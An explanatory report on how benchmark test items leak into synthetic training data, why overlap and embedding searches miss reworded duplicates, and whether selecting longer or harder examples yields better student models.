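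A developer is more likely to get a good test by pooling questions from several generators and having someone other than the generators check the answer key. It also makes sense to try the generators first on a subject that already has a trusted test, since a model's general ability doesn't predict how well it writes tests. Majurski and Matuszek don't yet consider their method suitable for the strongest models.

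## How does benchmark contamination enter generated data, and why do length and labels not reveal it?

Developers try to prevent benchmark contamination by searching their training data for test items and removing any they find. Generated data makes this search harder because a model that writes a million tasks can reproduce a test item in different words without anyone intending it.

### How test items get into generated data

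*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, lists three ways for test items to enter a large training set. Web pages quote them, developers build synthetic data from benchmark problems, and some public datasets include the benchmarks' test questions. Developers can build on benchmark problems without intending to cheat. For example, a developer who wants more school arithmetic might give a model a few hundred existing problems as seeds and ask for variations on each. If some of the seeds are test problems, a model trained on the generated problems will learn from close variations of the test.

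A teacher can also write test items without a seed, because it may have seen them in training. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that CodeAlpaca, a set of programming exercises written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, contains reworded versions of 12.8% of the problems in HumanEval, a widely used programming test. Whether GPT-3.5 memorized those problems or produced the same simple exercises independently, the effect on a student's score is the same.

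Some figures in *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on another open model family, fit the idea that teacher models repeat familiar questions when they generate the questions themselves. A check for matches with benchmarks removed 2,019 of 264,257 conversations (0.76%) from a set made with Magpie, a method in which the model writes both the user's question and the answer. The check removed one of 48,093 conversations from a set of text-rewriting tasks. But a match doesn't prove copying, since the same check removed 17% of a multilingual set, mostly by mistake.

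Many developers now also have models reword existing text to produce more training data. If the original text quotes a test item, each rewording can produce another version of that item. Translation has a similar effect. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which describes web text translated into 36 languages, warns that translated test items can go undetected in a text comparison and still raise scores. The team therefore looked for test items in the original text before translating it.

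A teacher model trained on test questions might raise a student's score even if the data it generates contains none of those questions. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model on GPQA questions, including those in the GPQA Diamond test. They then had it respond to general instructions unrelated to GPQA and trained a smaller student on the responses. The student's score on GPQA Diamond rose from 26.3% to 31.3%. Responses from a teacher that had not trained on GPQA left the score at 26.3%.

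The gain is only ten of 198 questions, from a starting point close to the 25% expected from guessing, so it could be luck. Mansurov and colleagues found a larger gap on ARC-Challenge, a school science test, where the same student scored 57.3% with the benchmark-trained teacher and 49.2% with the other. But that teacher was trained only on ARC's training questions, so it could pass on skill at the task but not test answers. Students from the Gemma family gained less than one point on ARC. If the effect is real, searching the student's training data could not reveal it.

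### Duplicates and legitimate practice

An exact duplicate repeats a test item word for word, apart from formatting. A semantic duplicate has different wording, but learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026, *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*). This definition includes training items that ask for more than the test item does, such as an exercise on sorting a list of names and removing the repeats when the test item asks only for the sorting. An exercise that covers only part of the test item doesn't count.

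Training on a benchmark's official training questions, like the GSM8K problems in the Claude dataset, is not contamination in this sense. *K2-Horizon* counted only matches with the test questions when checking for GSM8K and ARC contamination.

Practice on similar problems still limits what a score shows. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) compares two hypothetical models, one that has seen three GSM8K-style problems and one that has seen 10,000. The next problem may require real reasoning from the first model, while the second may only need to complete a familiar pattern.

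### Overlap matching and embedding search

The usual way to look for duplicates is overlap matching. A program cuts each test item into runs of consecutive words, often 8 to 13 words long, and searches the training data for the same runs. It works well on exact copies. Here is an invented test item, followed by a rewording that might appear in a synthetic dataset:

- A baker fills 12 trays with 8 rolls each and sells three quarters of them before noon. How many rolls are left?
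- Before lunch, a bakery sold 75% of the rolls it had made that day. If it had baked a dozen batches of eight, how many were still on the shelf?

The test item and the rewording have the same solution, 12 × 8 × ¼ = 24. The test item has 22 words, but the longest run it shares with the rewording is two words, "how many". A check for shared eight-word runs would therefore miss the rewording. A three-word check would miss it too, and would also flag a large amount of uncontaminated text.

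Overlap matching can also flag different questions as duplicates. Yang and colleagues give an example of two group theory questions that it would match because both end with the same four answer options.

Embedding search compares meaning instead of wording. The program takes the lists of numbers that an embedding model produces for two texts, *a* and *b*, and measures how closely they point in the same direction:

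cosine similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The value is 1 when the directions are the same. The two bakery problems should score high, but a problem about the price of rolls might too, even though its solution is different. *From Amateur to Master* (2025) compared generated study material with benchmark questions and inspected the closest pairs. Even in pairs with a similarity above 0.9, the generated texts just covered topics that anyone learning the subject would study. A developer who lowers the threshold to catch more duplicates therefore also throws away more good data.

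Yang and colleagues proposed using embedding search to make a shortlist, then asking a strong language model whether each shortlisted pair is the same problem. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a recent version of this method at NVIDIA. To test it, the team produced more than 10,000 altered copies of benchmark questions, including paraphrases and translations, and mixed them with a similar number of unrelated questions from the same fields. The judging model caught 87.5% of the altered copies from Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 79.1% of those from GPQA Diamond, with a single false alarm, so even a careful search misses some duplicates.

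*Rufus-Air* (2026), which describes a training recipe for an open model, combined overlap matching with embedding search and checked the closest pairs by hand for the benchmarks most prone to leaks. The developers removed 4,187 examples but say such filters can't rule out all leakage.

Yang and colleagues also showed how much reworded items can matter. They trained models with 13 billion parameters on reworded test questions that overlap matching didn't catch, then gave them the original tests:

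| Test | Before | After training on reworded questions |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 54.8% | 85.9% |
| GSM8K | 28.7% | 95.3% |
| HumanEval | 36.0% | 81.1% |

GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, scored 67.0% on HumanEval. The experiment shows a possible effect rather than a typical one, because the training data consisted of reworded test items and, for MMLU, the models were trained on them 16 times. Accidental duplicates would be scattered among millions of other examples.

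### The search of Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues studied how common accidental duplicates are and how much they help at a realistic rate. They chose Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, because its training data is public. They searched all of its fine-tuning data and a 1% sample of its initial training data, about 260 gigabytes of text in all.

The team embedded every text and compared it with two programming tests. MBPP contains short Python exercises, such as flattening a nested list, and the other contains Codeforces contest problems. For each test item, they took up to 100 of the closest texts from each of five training datasets. Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each text was a duplicate of the item, and the larger Gemini 3 Pro checked those that Flash flagged.

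The search found semantic duplicates for 75.9% of the Codeforces problems and for every MBPP problem. If it had checked only the single closest text per problem, the Codeforces figure would have been 28.4%.

Even a low error rate matters in this kind of search, because a judge that wrongly accepts 5% of unrelated texts will almost certainly accept at least one if it checks a hundred. On pairs that the team had labelled by hand, Gemini 3 Flash accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates. Such errors are unlikely to explain the MBPP result, though, since for about 90% of the problems the single closest text was a duplicate. The judge also missed some real duplicates, including 30.4% of the Codeforces pairs in which the training problem was the more general one. Partly for that reason, the team considers its figures lower bounds.

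The MBPP result probably reflects MBPP as much as Olmo 3. Any large collection of code will contain a function that flattens a list, and a developer could hardly remove every such function without damaging the training data.

Spiesberger and colleagues then ran published filters on the duplicates they had found. The table shows the share of duplicate pairs that each would have removed:

| Filter | Codeforces | MBPP |
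|---|---|---|
| 50-character match, as for GPT-4 | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| 13-word overlap, as for GPT-3 | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Olmo 3's own procedure | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's procedure | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| All methods tried, combined | 10.9% | 0.6% |

These percentages would be higher on raw data, because the Olmo team had already filtered its data before publishing it, which presumably removed many of the copies that such filters catch. But Olmo 3 was trained on the duplicates that remained.

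The search also found copies from ZebraLogic, a test of 1,000 logic puzzles in which the solver works out, for instance, who lives in which house and owns which pet. At least 49.5% of the puzzles appeared word for word in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data, and the Olmo team had reported a ZebraLogic score. That score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, which Spiesberger and colleagues think is probably due to training on the puzzles. The Olmo team has since fixed the error. An overlap check against ZebraLogic should have caught these copies, so contamination can also come from an oversight.

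### How much duplicates raise scores

To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark's items, then tested it on the originals of that half (the "seen" items) and on the other half, which had no duplicates in the fine-tuning data (the "unseen" items). Besides MBPP and ZebraLogic, the study used the murder mysteries from MuSR. A program builds each mystery from a tree of facts about two suspects, so the team could make semantic duplicates by having a model write a new story from the same tree.

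As a control, the team also fine-tuned Olmo 3 on the texts in its own training data that were most similar to the benchmark but not duplicates. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Benchmark | Before | Exact duplicates, seen | Exact duplicates, unseen | Semantic duplicates, seen | Semantic duplicates, unseen | Similar non-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 85.8 | 86.2 | 68.6 |
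| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 48.8 |

The results varied widely between benchmarks. On MuSR, semantic duplicates helped about as much as exact ones. On ZebraLogic, paraphrased puzzles hardly helped, and puzzles that the team had also shuffled and moved to new subject matter lowered accuracy to about 28%. The ZebraLogic results are hard to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of the puzzles.

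Similar non-duplicates gave no clear improvement on any benchmark, which suggests that a shared topic is not enough to raise scores. This evidence is weak for MuSR because nothing in the Olmo data closely resembled the mysteries, with the highest similarity around 0.4. A stronger control would use new mysteries built from different trees.

The gain on unseen items is more surprising, because none of them had a duplicate in the fine-tuning data. Learning to solve some murder mysteries helped the model solve others from the same generator, much as training on a training split would. A developer therefore can't get a clean score just by removing the test items that have duplicates.

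Fine-tuning on nothing but duplicates is unrealistic, so the team also ran an experiment with a lower dose. In the MBPP search, about 40% of the closest 0.1% of texts were duplicates of a given problem, which gives a rate of 0.4 × 0.001, or 4 in 10,000. The team took 10,000 ordinary training examples and replaced 500 of them with semantic duplicates of 125 MuSR mysteries, four for each. They then trained three models on this mixture and three on the original examples, for ten passes through the data. The models trained on the mixture led by the following margins:

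| Model | Seen items | Unseen items |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 points | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 points | 11.4 points |

The Olmo result is the least certain. Halfway through training, the contaminated and uncontaminated models did not differ on unseen items, and part of the final gap came from the uncontaminated model's drop from 57.4% to 51.0%. Both Qwen models already showed a clear gap by the halfway point.

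The amount of contamination is also realistic only in that the rate for each test item matches the MBPP estimate. MBPP's simple exercises have far more natural equivalents than most tests do, and the search found no natural duplicates of MuSR. Because the team duplicated 125 items at once, 5% of the training examples were murder mysteries. Real training data might contain fewer of them, so a model trained on it might improve less.

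Spiesberger and colleagues call the effect "shallow generalization" because the gains mostly didn't carry over to related tests. After Olmo 3 was fine-tuned on MuSR duplicates alone, its accuracy on True Detective, another set of mysteries, stayed between 27.7% and 29.8%, compared with 28.3% before. But guessing would give about 24%, and a test that a model can barely do is unlikely to show a modest improvement. Semantic duplicates of MBPP did raise the HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%, though, and the contaminated Qwen3 model improved slightly on True Detective.

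Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that their control tests are imperfect. They also note that the experiments with duplicates alone used LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters, and that full fine-tuning might give effects of a different size. Olmo 3 may not be typical of commercial models. The training sets of commercial models are larger and probably contain more deliberate rewordings, so the researchers expect more duplicates there, but outsiders can't check. They conclude that benchmark gains are partly shallow, but warn against reading the results as proof that the gains are illusory.

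### Why another audit found almost nothing

An audit of generated data from the same year, *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026), seems to point the other way. The researchers had small models reword web pages as tutorials, tables, lists of questions and mathematics problems, then flagged any document that shared ten consecutive words with a test item. Among their own combinations of model and format, the most contaminated had 5,991 flagged documents out of about 10.5 million, or 0.057%. They call the contamination negligible.

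The two studies looked for different things. A ten-word match finds copies and near-copies but would miss the bakery rewording. Niklaus and colleagues also report 735 matches per billion tokens in their reworded text, compared with 841 in the web pages it came from, and take this as a sign that rewording doesn't add contamination. But rewording a page that quotes a test item can break up the matching words without changing the underlying problem, so we would expect fewer matches even if the amount of contaminated content stayed the same.

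The percentages also have different denominators. Niklaus and colleagues report the share of documents that match a test item, while Spiesberger and colleagues report the share of test items that have a match. Suppose a dataset has ten million documents and a test has 250 questions, each with four duplicates in the data. The 1,000 duplicates are only 0.01% of the documents, but they cover the whole test. In a real case, NVIDIA removed 20,671 examples from the data for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*. These were about 0.09% of the total but matched 6.0% of the questions in 30 benchmarks.

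Both findings can therefore be true. Niklaus and colleagues give good evidence that their reworded web pages contain few verbatim test items, but a ten-word match can't show whether the pages contain many semantic duplicates.

### Why the charts don't show contamination

A semantic duplicate can have any length. A model could expand the bakery problem into a page-long story or cut it to a single line, and the teacher's answer could take 50 tokens or 2,000, depending on how much the teacher usually writes. As in the Claude dataset, the label doesn't reveal the duplicate either, because thousands of arithmetic problems that aren't in any test would have the same label.

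Even if all the duplicates had the same length or label, the charts would barely change. At the rate NVIDIA found, a dataset of a million tasks would contain about 900 duplicates. If all of them were labeled "hard", they would raise the share of hard tasks by at most 0.09 percentage points.

Contamination does affect pass rates, but it makes familiar items look easier than they are. In the lower-dose experiment, duplicates raised accuracy on seen items by 13 to 17 points. Suppose a developer keeps only tasks that a model solves in fewer than half of its attempts. A problem with a 40% pass rate would qualify, but if exposure had raised the rate to 55%, the developer would probably discard it as too easy.

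Discarding the problem happens to remove a test item from the training data, but a developer can't rely on this. A different model that had never seen the problem might solve it only 40% of the time, and a filter based on that model would keep it. Filters for correct answers instead tend to keep test items, because a teacher is more likely to answer a memorised question correctly.

Changing a task can help show whether it is easy or merely familiar. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes a test that uses small edits to change a question's meaning. If the baker sells half of the rolls instead of three quarters, the answer becomes 48, and a model that still answers 24 is probably recalling the original.

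Contamination can also distort comparisons between easy and hard tasks. In the Olmo 3 data, easier Codeforces problems were more likely to have a semantic duplicate, perhaps because simple algorithms appear in more places. Suppose a model with no duplicates in its training data would solve 60% of easy problems and 40% of hard ones, and a duplicate raises the chance of solving a problem by 15 percentage points. If 90% of the easy problems and 50% of the hard ones have duplicates, the measured rates are 73.5% and 47.5%. The gap grows from 20 points to 26, which makes the hard problems look harder relative to the easy ones than they are.

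This has no standard correction because the pattern can reverse. In ZebraLogic, at least 70% of the puzzles with grids of 4 × 4 or larger had exact copies in the Olmo data, compared with 49.5% or slightly more of all puzzles, so smaller puzzles were less likely to have copies. Larger grids are generally harder, so contamination would have made the hard puzzles look easier relative to the rest.

### Does contamination change output length?

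No one seems to have directly measured how contamination changes the length of a model's output. A few observations suggest that it could make outputs either longer or shorter.

A model that has memorized an answer might skip the working. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* reports that models sometimes gave the right answer with no reasoning trace on MGSM, a multilingual set of arithmetic problems. The models may have memorized these answers, or they may have worked them out internally.

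A model can also memorize an answer and still write out all the steps. *LogitTrace* (2025), a paper on detecting contamination, gives an example in which a problem was reduced to a few keywords and the model still produced the correct answer and a full explanation. A student model that learned a test item from a teacher's long trace might likewise give the answer with a similarly long trace.

Contamination could also affect length indirectly by raising the pass rate, since wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones to the same question. The invented hard question from earlier had a pass rate of 30%, with averages of 6,000 tokens for correct answers and 9,000 for wrong ones. If contamination raised the pass rate to 45% and changed nothing else, the average length would fall from 8,100 tokens to 0.45 × 6,000 + 0.55 × 9,000 = 7,650. That drop of about 6% is too small to notice compared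 with the differences between teachers.

Researchers could measure the effect by training two copies of a model, one with duplicates and one without, and comparing the lengths of their answers to the same questions. Spiesberger and colleagues have already trained such pairs and sampled 20 answers per question from each model, but they report only accuracy.

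## Does training on longer or harder examples produce better models?

Long outputs and "hard" labels might identify the examples that a student model learns most from, even though they don't show that tasks are correct or new. Researchers have tested this by comparing students trained on examples chosen by length or difficulty with students trained on randomly chosen examples. The results conflict, partly because a "longer" example can be a question that takes more work, a wordier answer to the same question, or two unrelated problems joined together.

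### The 1,000 longest responses

Before reasoning traces became common, most of this research concerned everyday requests, such as planning a holiday. A standard dataset was Alpaca, which has 52,000 requests with responses by an OpenAI model. Other teams tried to do better with fewer examples. AlpaGasus scored Alpaca's examples with GPT-3.5-Turbo and kept the best. LIMA took 750 examples from web forums and added 250 written by its own team.

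Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, tried a much simpler rule, keeping the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on each dataset and had GPT-4 compare the resulting models' responses to 1,030 new requests. The model trained on the longest responses won 46.3% of its comparisons with the model trained on LIMA, lost 28.3%, and tied the rest.

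Judging models tend to favour long responses, so the team checked whether this explained the result:

- A second judge, Google's PaLM-2, also preferred the student trained on the longest responses.
- The LIMA student wrote responses of similar length, so length can't explain its defeat.
- The team made the students trained on AlpaGasus and on all of Alpaca write more, by blocking the end marker until they had written 150 tokens. Both judges still preferred the other student. They did so again when the team used prompts to bring the lengths closer together.
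- People who were told to ignore length compared the student with one trained on all of Alpaca. It won 71.0% of 425 judgements.
- On multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, where a long response earns nothing, the student did about as well as the AlpaGasus student. The LIMA student did better than both.

These checks make it unlikely that the judges' preference for length produced the result, but they don't show that length made the examples good. When GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrote the same 1,000 responses to improve their style and detail, the student's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on another test rose from 3.16% to 6.00%, while its responses became slightly shorter. LIMA's training responses were also more than twice as long as the selected Alpaca ones, but the student trained on them still lost to the one trained on the Alpaca responses. Zhao and colleagues conclude that length alone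 is not sufficient.

Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found much the same on three datasets. Training on the longest responses beat training on examples selected by quality score or for variety, though on one dataset 1,000 examples were too few to beat training on everything. On benchmarks that don't call for long text, the model trained on Alpaca's longest responses averaged 49.9%, compared with 47.9% for one trained on a random selection. But selecting by length also changed the mix of requests. In about 70% of the selected Alpaca requests, the main verb was "write", "generate", "create" or "compose". The gain could therefore come from practice at writing tasks as well as from length.

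*Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder* (Yang, Nie and colleagues, 2025) later reported less favourable results for training on the longest responses. It used IFEval, in which a program checks whether a response obeys explicit rules, such as mentioning a keyword at least three times. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on Alpaca's 1,000 longest responses met all the rules for 19.4% of the prompts, compared with 36.2% for one trained on the whole dataset. Most of that loss comes from having so few examples, since even the best selection of 1,000 reached only 26.8%. But when the team compared five or six selection methods on two datasets at three sizes, choosing the longest responses gave the lowest score in five of the six comparisons.

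The same team looked for a reason long responses might help. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into many separate features. The number of features a text activated had a correlation of 0.92 with the text's length. This fits the idea that long responses contain more to learn, although any longer text has room for more features, useful or not.

### Choosing questions by length or difficulty

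For reasoning models, the strongest evidence for length and difficulty as measures of task quality comes from the question-selection experiments by Guha and colleagues. Every condition used 31,600 examples, the same seven-billion-parameter student and the same teacher, DeepSeek-R1, so only the way the team chose the questions differed.

GPT-4o-mini rated the difficulty of the questions. For mathematics and science, it used a ten-point scale that runs from school exercises to the hardest olympiad problems. In the length conditions, answers from a small OpenAI model were used only to judge the questions, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the training answers.

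The table shows each student's average score, in percent, on eight benchmarks in mathematics, code and science:

| How the team chose the questions | Mathematics questions | Code questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of GPT-4.1-mini's answers | 41.9 | 40.5 | 35.9 |
| Length of GPT-4.1-nano's answers | 39.4 | 42.2 | 35.6 |
| Length of GPT-4o-mini's answers | 6.8 | 40.8 | 34.9 |
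| Difficulty rating by GPT-4o-mini | 35.5 | 43.0 | 33.5 |
| Random choice | 35.2 | 39.7 | 33.8 |

The best method beat random choice by 6.7 points with mathematics questions, 3.3 with code and 2.1 with science. Selecting questions by the length of GPT-4.1-mini's answers produced larger gains on benchmarks in the same subject as the questions. Student models scored 66.0% instead of 56.6% in mathematics, and 50.9% instead of 44.6% in science. Picking the best of the 12 to 14 methods tried per subject overstates its advantage a little, but luck is unlikely to explain the nine-point gain in mathematics.

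Selecting questions by difficulty rating had much less effect. With mathematics and science questions, students trained on the selected questions scored within half a point of those trained on random ones, which is about the size of the standard error. With code questions, selecting by difficulty gave the highest average, but the whole gain came from the mathematics benchmarks (56.0%, compared with 50.2% for random selection) and the science benchmarks (46.4%, compared with 40.5%). On the code benchmarks, the student scored 27.7%, compared with 28.6% for random selection. Perhaps the harder programming questions led DeepSeek-R1 to write traces that were better practice in general reasoning, but the experiment can't confirm this.

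Selecting training questions by answer length can fail badly. Choosing mathematics questions by the length of GPT-4o-mini's answers produced a student model that scored only 6.8, although the same model's answer lengths worked reasonably well for code and science. One possible cause is that the longest answers were repetitive loops, so the method selected questions that confuse a small model instead of questions that need a lot of work.

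The total number of training tokens is a possible confound, because questions that get long answers from GPT-4.1-mini probably also get long traces from DeepSeek-R1.

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *SELECT2REASON*, also found that both measures helped. Their pool was about 196,000 mathematics problems with traces by DeepSeek-R1, all of which had reached the right answer. They trained a seven-billion-parameter student on different tenths of the pool and tested it on AIME 2024, a set of 30 American competition problems, with 16 attempts at each:

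| Training examples | Score on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Random tenth | 33.1% |
| Hardest tenth | 41.0% |
| Longest tenth | 42.5% |
| Tenth chosen by both measures | 43.3% |
| Whole pool | 46.5% |

The difficulty score came from a model that answered 1 for a difficult question and 0 for any other. The team used the model's probabilities for the two replies instead of the reply itself:

difficulty = *p*(1) / (*p*(0) + *p*(1))

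The team had first fine-tuned this judge on questions that the original student had solved or failed, so its score was tied to measured results. That may be why it worked better here than GPT-4o-mini's ratings did for mathematics in OpenThoughts. To combine the measures, the team ranked every example on each and took a weighted average of the two ranks. The average worked best with three quarters of the weight on length.

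The team also trained students on the shortest traces, and on some tests these students did worse than before the training. This is weak evidence about the effect of length, because some of the shortest traces were empty and another was for a question about the sum of 6, 4 and 30. Comparing the longest tenth with a random tenth is fairer, but as in OpenThoughts, the longest tenth contained more text. The students went through each set the same number of times, so those trained on the longest traces saw more text in total.

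### Choosing answers to the same question

In the answer-filtering experiments described earlier, Guha and colleagues also tried keeping only the eight shortest or the eight longest of the 16 answers to each question. The table compares the students' average scores on the same eight benchmarks with those for a random half and for all the answers:

| Answers kept | Mathematics | Code | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
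| All 63,200 | 41.9 | 42.2 | 38.3 |
| Random half | 41.6 | 39.8 | 36.5 |
| Shortest half | 41.1 | 42.0 | 36.2 |
| Longest half | 40.5 | 41.0 | 37.5 |

In mathematics, the four student models scored within 1.4 points of each other, and the one trained on the longest answers scored lowest. In code, the models trained on the shortest half and the longest half of the examples both beat the model trained on a random half. It is very unlikely that shorter and longer examples both help, so differences of a point or two probably come from chance in training.

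Science was the exception, where the longest half scored one point higher than the random half and 1.3 points higher than the shortest. Guha and colleagues call selecting the longest answers the best answer filter for that subject. But the longest and random halves both scored 48.8% on the science benchmarks, and the lead came from code and mathematics. Given the spread in the code column, a one-point lead is weak evidence of a real difference between subjects.

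The two sets of experiments suggest that length can help a developer choose questions but is little help in deciding which answers to keep. That would fit the earlier evidence, in which longer outputs correlated with harder questions but not with better answers to the same question.

Other explanations are possible. The longest and shortest halves of 16 answers may not differ enough in length to matter, and comparing the single longest and shortest answers would be a stronger test. The team had already selected the mathematics questions for length, so even the shorter answers may have contained plenty of working.

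### Long problems or hard problems?

The selection experiments can't easily separate length from difficulty, because selecting for one usually selects for the other. In *ScaleDiff* (2025), problems that a model classed as difficult had much longer solutions than those it classed as simple.

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Long Is More Important Than Difficult for Training Reasoning Models*, tried to separate the effects of length and difficulty by making easy examples long. In one experiment, each easy example joined two unrelated problems, such as how long 48 blacksmiths need to shoe 60 horses and how many hot dogs are left over after packing 25,197,624 of them in fours. Each hard example was a single problem, such as finding the angle at which a falling ladder starts to slip. The two sets had the same number of examples, with reasoning of similar length.

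The students did about equally well, and at 32 billion parameters both scored 33.3% on AIME 2024. In another experiment, the team had a model build problems from lists of mathematical topics, either as several easy parts or as one complex question. A seven-billion-parameter student scored 13.3% after training on the easy parts and 10% after training on the complex questions. That gap is one problem in 30, far too small to show that the easy parts were better training data.

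The equal scores are evidence that a student doesn't need hard problems, at least at this scale. They are weaker evidence that difficulty has no value, because a test with 30 problems would miss a modest benefit. The hard examples may also have been faulty. The one the paper prints asks when "the quadratic equation has no real roots" but doesn't give the equation. If such faults were more common in the hard set, they could have hidden a benefit of difficulty.

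The team then sorted problems of the same difficulty into four groups by reasoning length (about 1,500, 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 tokens) and trained a 32-billion-parameter student model on 300 examples from each. From the shortest group to the longest, accuracy rose from 87.6% to nearly 93% on 500 MATH problems and from 56.9% to over 63% on GPQA Diamond. Each doubling of length added roughly the same number of points.

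Because the number of examples stayed at 300, the amount of training text rose along with the length of each example:

- 300 × 1,500 = 450,000 tokens
- 300 × 12,000 = 3,600,000 tokens

The student with the longest examples therefore had eight times as much training text. It might have done just as well with 2,400 examples of 1,500 tokens. The result shows that more tokens of reasoning helped, but not that each example has to be long.

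The same problem affects Long1K, the dataset that Shen and colleagues built from these findings. It has 1,000 examples, of which 800 are joined pairs of mathematics problems with about 32,000 tokens of reasoning each. A 32-billion-parameter student trained on it scored 95.6% on MATH and 71.1% on GPQA Diamond, which is impressive for so few examples. But a joined pair contains almost the same text as two separate examples. Counting it as one makes the dataset look smaller and its entries longer, without adding any reasoning. Training a student on the same problems unjoined would show whether joining them had any effect.

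A small experiment in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) varied difficulty without joining problems together, and kept length roughly constant. The researchers sorted problems into three levels by how often a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, solved them in 512 attempts. For each level, they trained a separate student model on 50 correct solutions, with average lengths between 3,300 and 3,800 tokens. The student trained on hard problems had the lowest score on one accuracy measure and the highest on the other. The researchers conclude that difficulty alone made no significant difference. Since the 50 solutions at each level covered only ten problems, the result could easily depend on which ten they were.

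### When filters and longer solutions made students worse

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMMReasoner*, trained a model to reason about images as well as text, and found that both kinds of filter lowered its average score on three benchmarks:

| Filter | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 55.2 |
| Length | 54.2 |
| Difficulty | 51.3 |

The length filter removed only extremely short examples, which is much milder than keeping only the longest. The difficulty filter used a form of pass rate based on how often the teacher's sampled answers were correct. This should be more reliable than a rating, but the student still scored nearly four points lower with the filter.

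Zhang and colleagues attribute the losses to a reduced variety of answers, and their other results make this plausible. With the same questions and no filter, the student scored 50.5 with one answer per question, 52.7 with two and 55.2 with eight. A filter that discards a large share of the answers could therefore do harm even if it chose well. In the OpenThoughts comparison, every selection method had to deliver the same number of examples, whereas Zhang and colleagues compared filtering with keeping everything, which is the choice a developer with a finished dataset faces.

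Longer solutions were clearly harmful as training data in an experiment by Toshniwal, Du and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMathInstruct-2*. They had Llama-3.1-405B solve problems from the MATH training set in two styles. The model's usual style divides the work into titled steps, the first of which often just restates the problem. The other style, which the team designed, goes straight to the calculation. Each dataset had the same questions and the same number of solutions to each question, about 260,000 in total.

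An eight-billion-parameter student scored 44.5% on MATH problems after training on the concise solutions and 40.6% after training on the verbose ones. Each score is an average over four training runs, with an uncertainty of less than one point. The concise solutions averaged 237 tokens and the verbose ones 331. (The paper calls the concise style 40% shorter, but these figures make it 28% shorter. The verbose style is 40% longer.) The student scored higher after training on less text, so additional text can't explain the improvement. But the two styles differ in layout and wording as well as length, and any of these could be responsible.

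The same team also compared teachers, and the one that wrote shorter solutions produced the better student. A student trained on solutions by the eight-billion-parameter model itself, which averaged 206 tokens, scored 30.1%. A student trained on solutions by the 405-billion-parameter model, which averaged 180 tokens, scored 37.9%. A developer who picked the dataset with longer solutions would have chosen the worse one.

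### What could reconcile the findings?

Recent papers still summarise this research differently. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites the finding that length matters more than difficulty. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) states that choosing questions by a strong model's difficulty scores works better than choosing them by length. *What properties of reasoning supervision are associated with improved downstream model quality?* (2026) reviews conflicting results, including one in which performance first rose with length and then fell, and concludes that length alone is not a sufficient guide.

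The benefit of keeping longer examples may depend on what the short ones in the pool are like. In *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025), keeping only the longest traces brought large gains, but the pool was noisy and its traces averaged only about 550 tokens. In such a pool, a length filter mostly removes examples with hardly any reasoning. In the OpenThoughts answer experiment, nearly every answer already contained a full trace, so the filter had fewer such examples to remove. This explanation fits the results, but a proper test would apply the same filter to a noisy pool and a clean one.

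The content of the extra tokens probably matters too. A long trace may contain attempts, checks and corrections that a student can learn from, while the verbose solutions in *OpenMathInstruct-2* mostly added headings and restatements. In *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026), the 4,000 longest traces trained better students than the 4,000 shortest, but the paper's own selection had fewer redundant steps than the longest traces and trained better students still. The traces came from four teachers, so choosing the longest may also have favoured the most verbose teacher.

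Studies may disagree about difficulty because some measured it better than others. Difficulty ratings by GPT-4o-mini did not help in mathematics, while scores from a judge trained on a student model's successes and failures helped. *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early* (2026) measures difficulty by how badly the student predicts the first 100 tokens of a trace. Combined with a method for keeping the examples varied, this beat existing selection methods by up to 1.7%. But measurement quality can't fully explain the disagreement, because the difficulty filter in *OpenMMReasoner* used measured results and did the most harm.

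The best training examples may also depend on the model being trained. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) compared answers to which a model already assigned high probability with answers to which it assigned low probability. The high-probability answers gave faster early progress, especially in smaller models. The low-probability answers became more useful for larger models that trained for longer, while small models often failed to learn from them and began repeating themselves. If long traces and hard problems act like low-probability answers, they would also help large models more than small ones, but the experiment didn't select by length or difficulty, so it didn't test this.

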